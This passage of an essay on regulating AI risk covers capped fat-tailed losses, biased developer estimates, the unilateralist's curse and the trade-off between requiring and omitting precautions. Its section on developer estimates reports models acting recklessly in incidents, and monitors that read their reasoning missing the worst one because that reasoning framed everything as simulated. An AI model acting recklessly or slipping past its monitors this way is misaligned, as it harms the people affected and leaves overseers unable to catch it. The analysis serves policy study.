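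Limiting the loss also helps in the example. With α at 1.01, counting every loss above 1,000V as 1,000V raises the threshold from 0.5 to 5.4 percent, and even a limit of a million V raises it to 3.2 percent. With a much fatter tail, at α = 0.5, the threshold is only 0.8 percent with a limit of 1,000V and 0.025 percent with a limit of a million V. Weitzman accepted that a limit makes the result finite, but he argued that the answer may then depend on where one sets the limit, and the criticism does not refute this. For AI, the limit is the most humanity could lose, which depends on the disputed question of how much future generations count.

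### Estimates from people with something to gain

Developers supply much of the evidence about their own systems, and a low estimate of the danger lets them move faster. This incentive can bias the estimate even when developers are honest, if it leads them to examine evidence of danger more critically than evidence of safety.

Anthropic's reports on its incidents illustrate the difficulty. In July 2026, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that reading after closer analysis found that the models had disregarded clear signs that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. The company said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote, and it blamed its wish to publish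 quickly. The first reading was more flattering, but Anthropic corrected it publicly and gave the outside evaluator METR broad access to investigate.

A developer's checks and monitors can also underestimate the danger. Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

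If developers typically report half the true risk, a regulator could apply a threshold of 2.2 percent to their reports instead of 4.3. But a developer that expects this correction can lower its estimate further. Outside testing and liability for damage are more reliable remedies. Liability makes a low estimate expensive for a company that turns out to be wrong. Outsiders have biases too, since people who choose to work on AI catastrophes probably thought the danger was high before they started.

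### The most optimistic developer decides

Honest and unbiased developers can still take too much risk as a group. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any one of several people can act alone, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile.

Suppose releasing a system would do more harm than good, and each developer estimates the net value of the release with a random error. If the true value is one standard error below break-even, each developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the release is a good idea. The chance that at least one of them releases the system is 58 percent with five developers and 82 percent with ten.

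If the five developers instead followed a majority vote, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 3 percent. Without a vote, they could bring the group's chance of error back down to 16 percent if each waited for an estimate at least 0.8 standard errors above break-even before acting alone. A developer that is the only one in favour of release should ask why the others looked at the same question and decided against it.

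The example assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers who rely on the same tests will tend to be wrong together, and then their number matters less. The curse can also block releases that are worth making. If any one of five regulators can block a release, the most pessimistic one decides. A release whose true value is one standard error above break-even would then face a 58 percent chance of rejection. A majority vote would reduce this to 3 percent too.

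### Wrongly requiring and wrongly omitting precautions

A regulator can mistakenly require precautions that lower total welfare, or mistakenly let developers skip precautions that would raise it. The 18 percent limit in the earlier example comes from comparing the losses from these two mistakes. Wrongly requiring precautions loses 0.385V and wrongly letting developers skip them loses 1.8V, so the regulator should require precautions unless they are more than 4.7 times as likely to lower total welfare as to raise it.

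The comparison also depends on how much an earlier finish is worth. The table uses the same two possible risks, 1 and 20 percent, and the same outside loss of 10V, with a discount rate of 3 percent a year where noted.

| How the earlier finish counts | Loss from requiring precautions if the risk is 1% | Loss from omitting them if the risk is 20% | Require precautions if the chance of the 20% risk is above |
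|---|---|---|---|
| Per-round scoring | 0.39V | 1.8V | 18% |
| 20-year race, discounted | 0.11V | 2V | 5% |
| 18-month race, discounted | None | 2.2V | Always require them |

In the 18-month race, precautions are worth taking even if the optimists are right about the risk, so the regulator doesn't need to settle the dispute.

Drug approval shows that the balance can also tip the other way. American regulators usually accept a 2.5 percent chance that a trial makes a useless drug look effective. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, compares the harm from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting good ones. It finds that the best limit would be around 25 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, but below 2.5 percent for less deadly conditions. By the same reasoning, an AI system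 that can harm only the patients in a trial should face a looser standard than one that can attack computer networks.

Regulators may not weigh the gain against the risk correctly on their own. The public blames them for a disaster they allowed, while people who die waiting for a cure rarely know that a rule delayed it. Regulators therefore have an incentive to be too cautious, whereas developers can profit from taking too little care. Too much caution is the easier mistake to correct, because a regulator can drop an unnecessary test later, while extinction is irreversible.

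When the risk is this uncertain, a regulator can instead work out how much a precaution would have to reduce it to be worth the cost. With annualised revenue of roughly $40 billion, OpenAI earns about $1.5 billion in two weeks. A two-week pause that cost the company all of that would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a $100 trillion disaster, about a year of world output, by 1 in 65,000. If the delay also cost the public nine times that amount, the pause would have to lower the chance by 1 in 6,500. A regulator who can't tell whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent may still be able to judge whether two weeks of security work would reduce it by that much.
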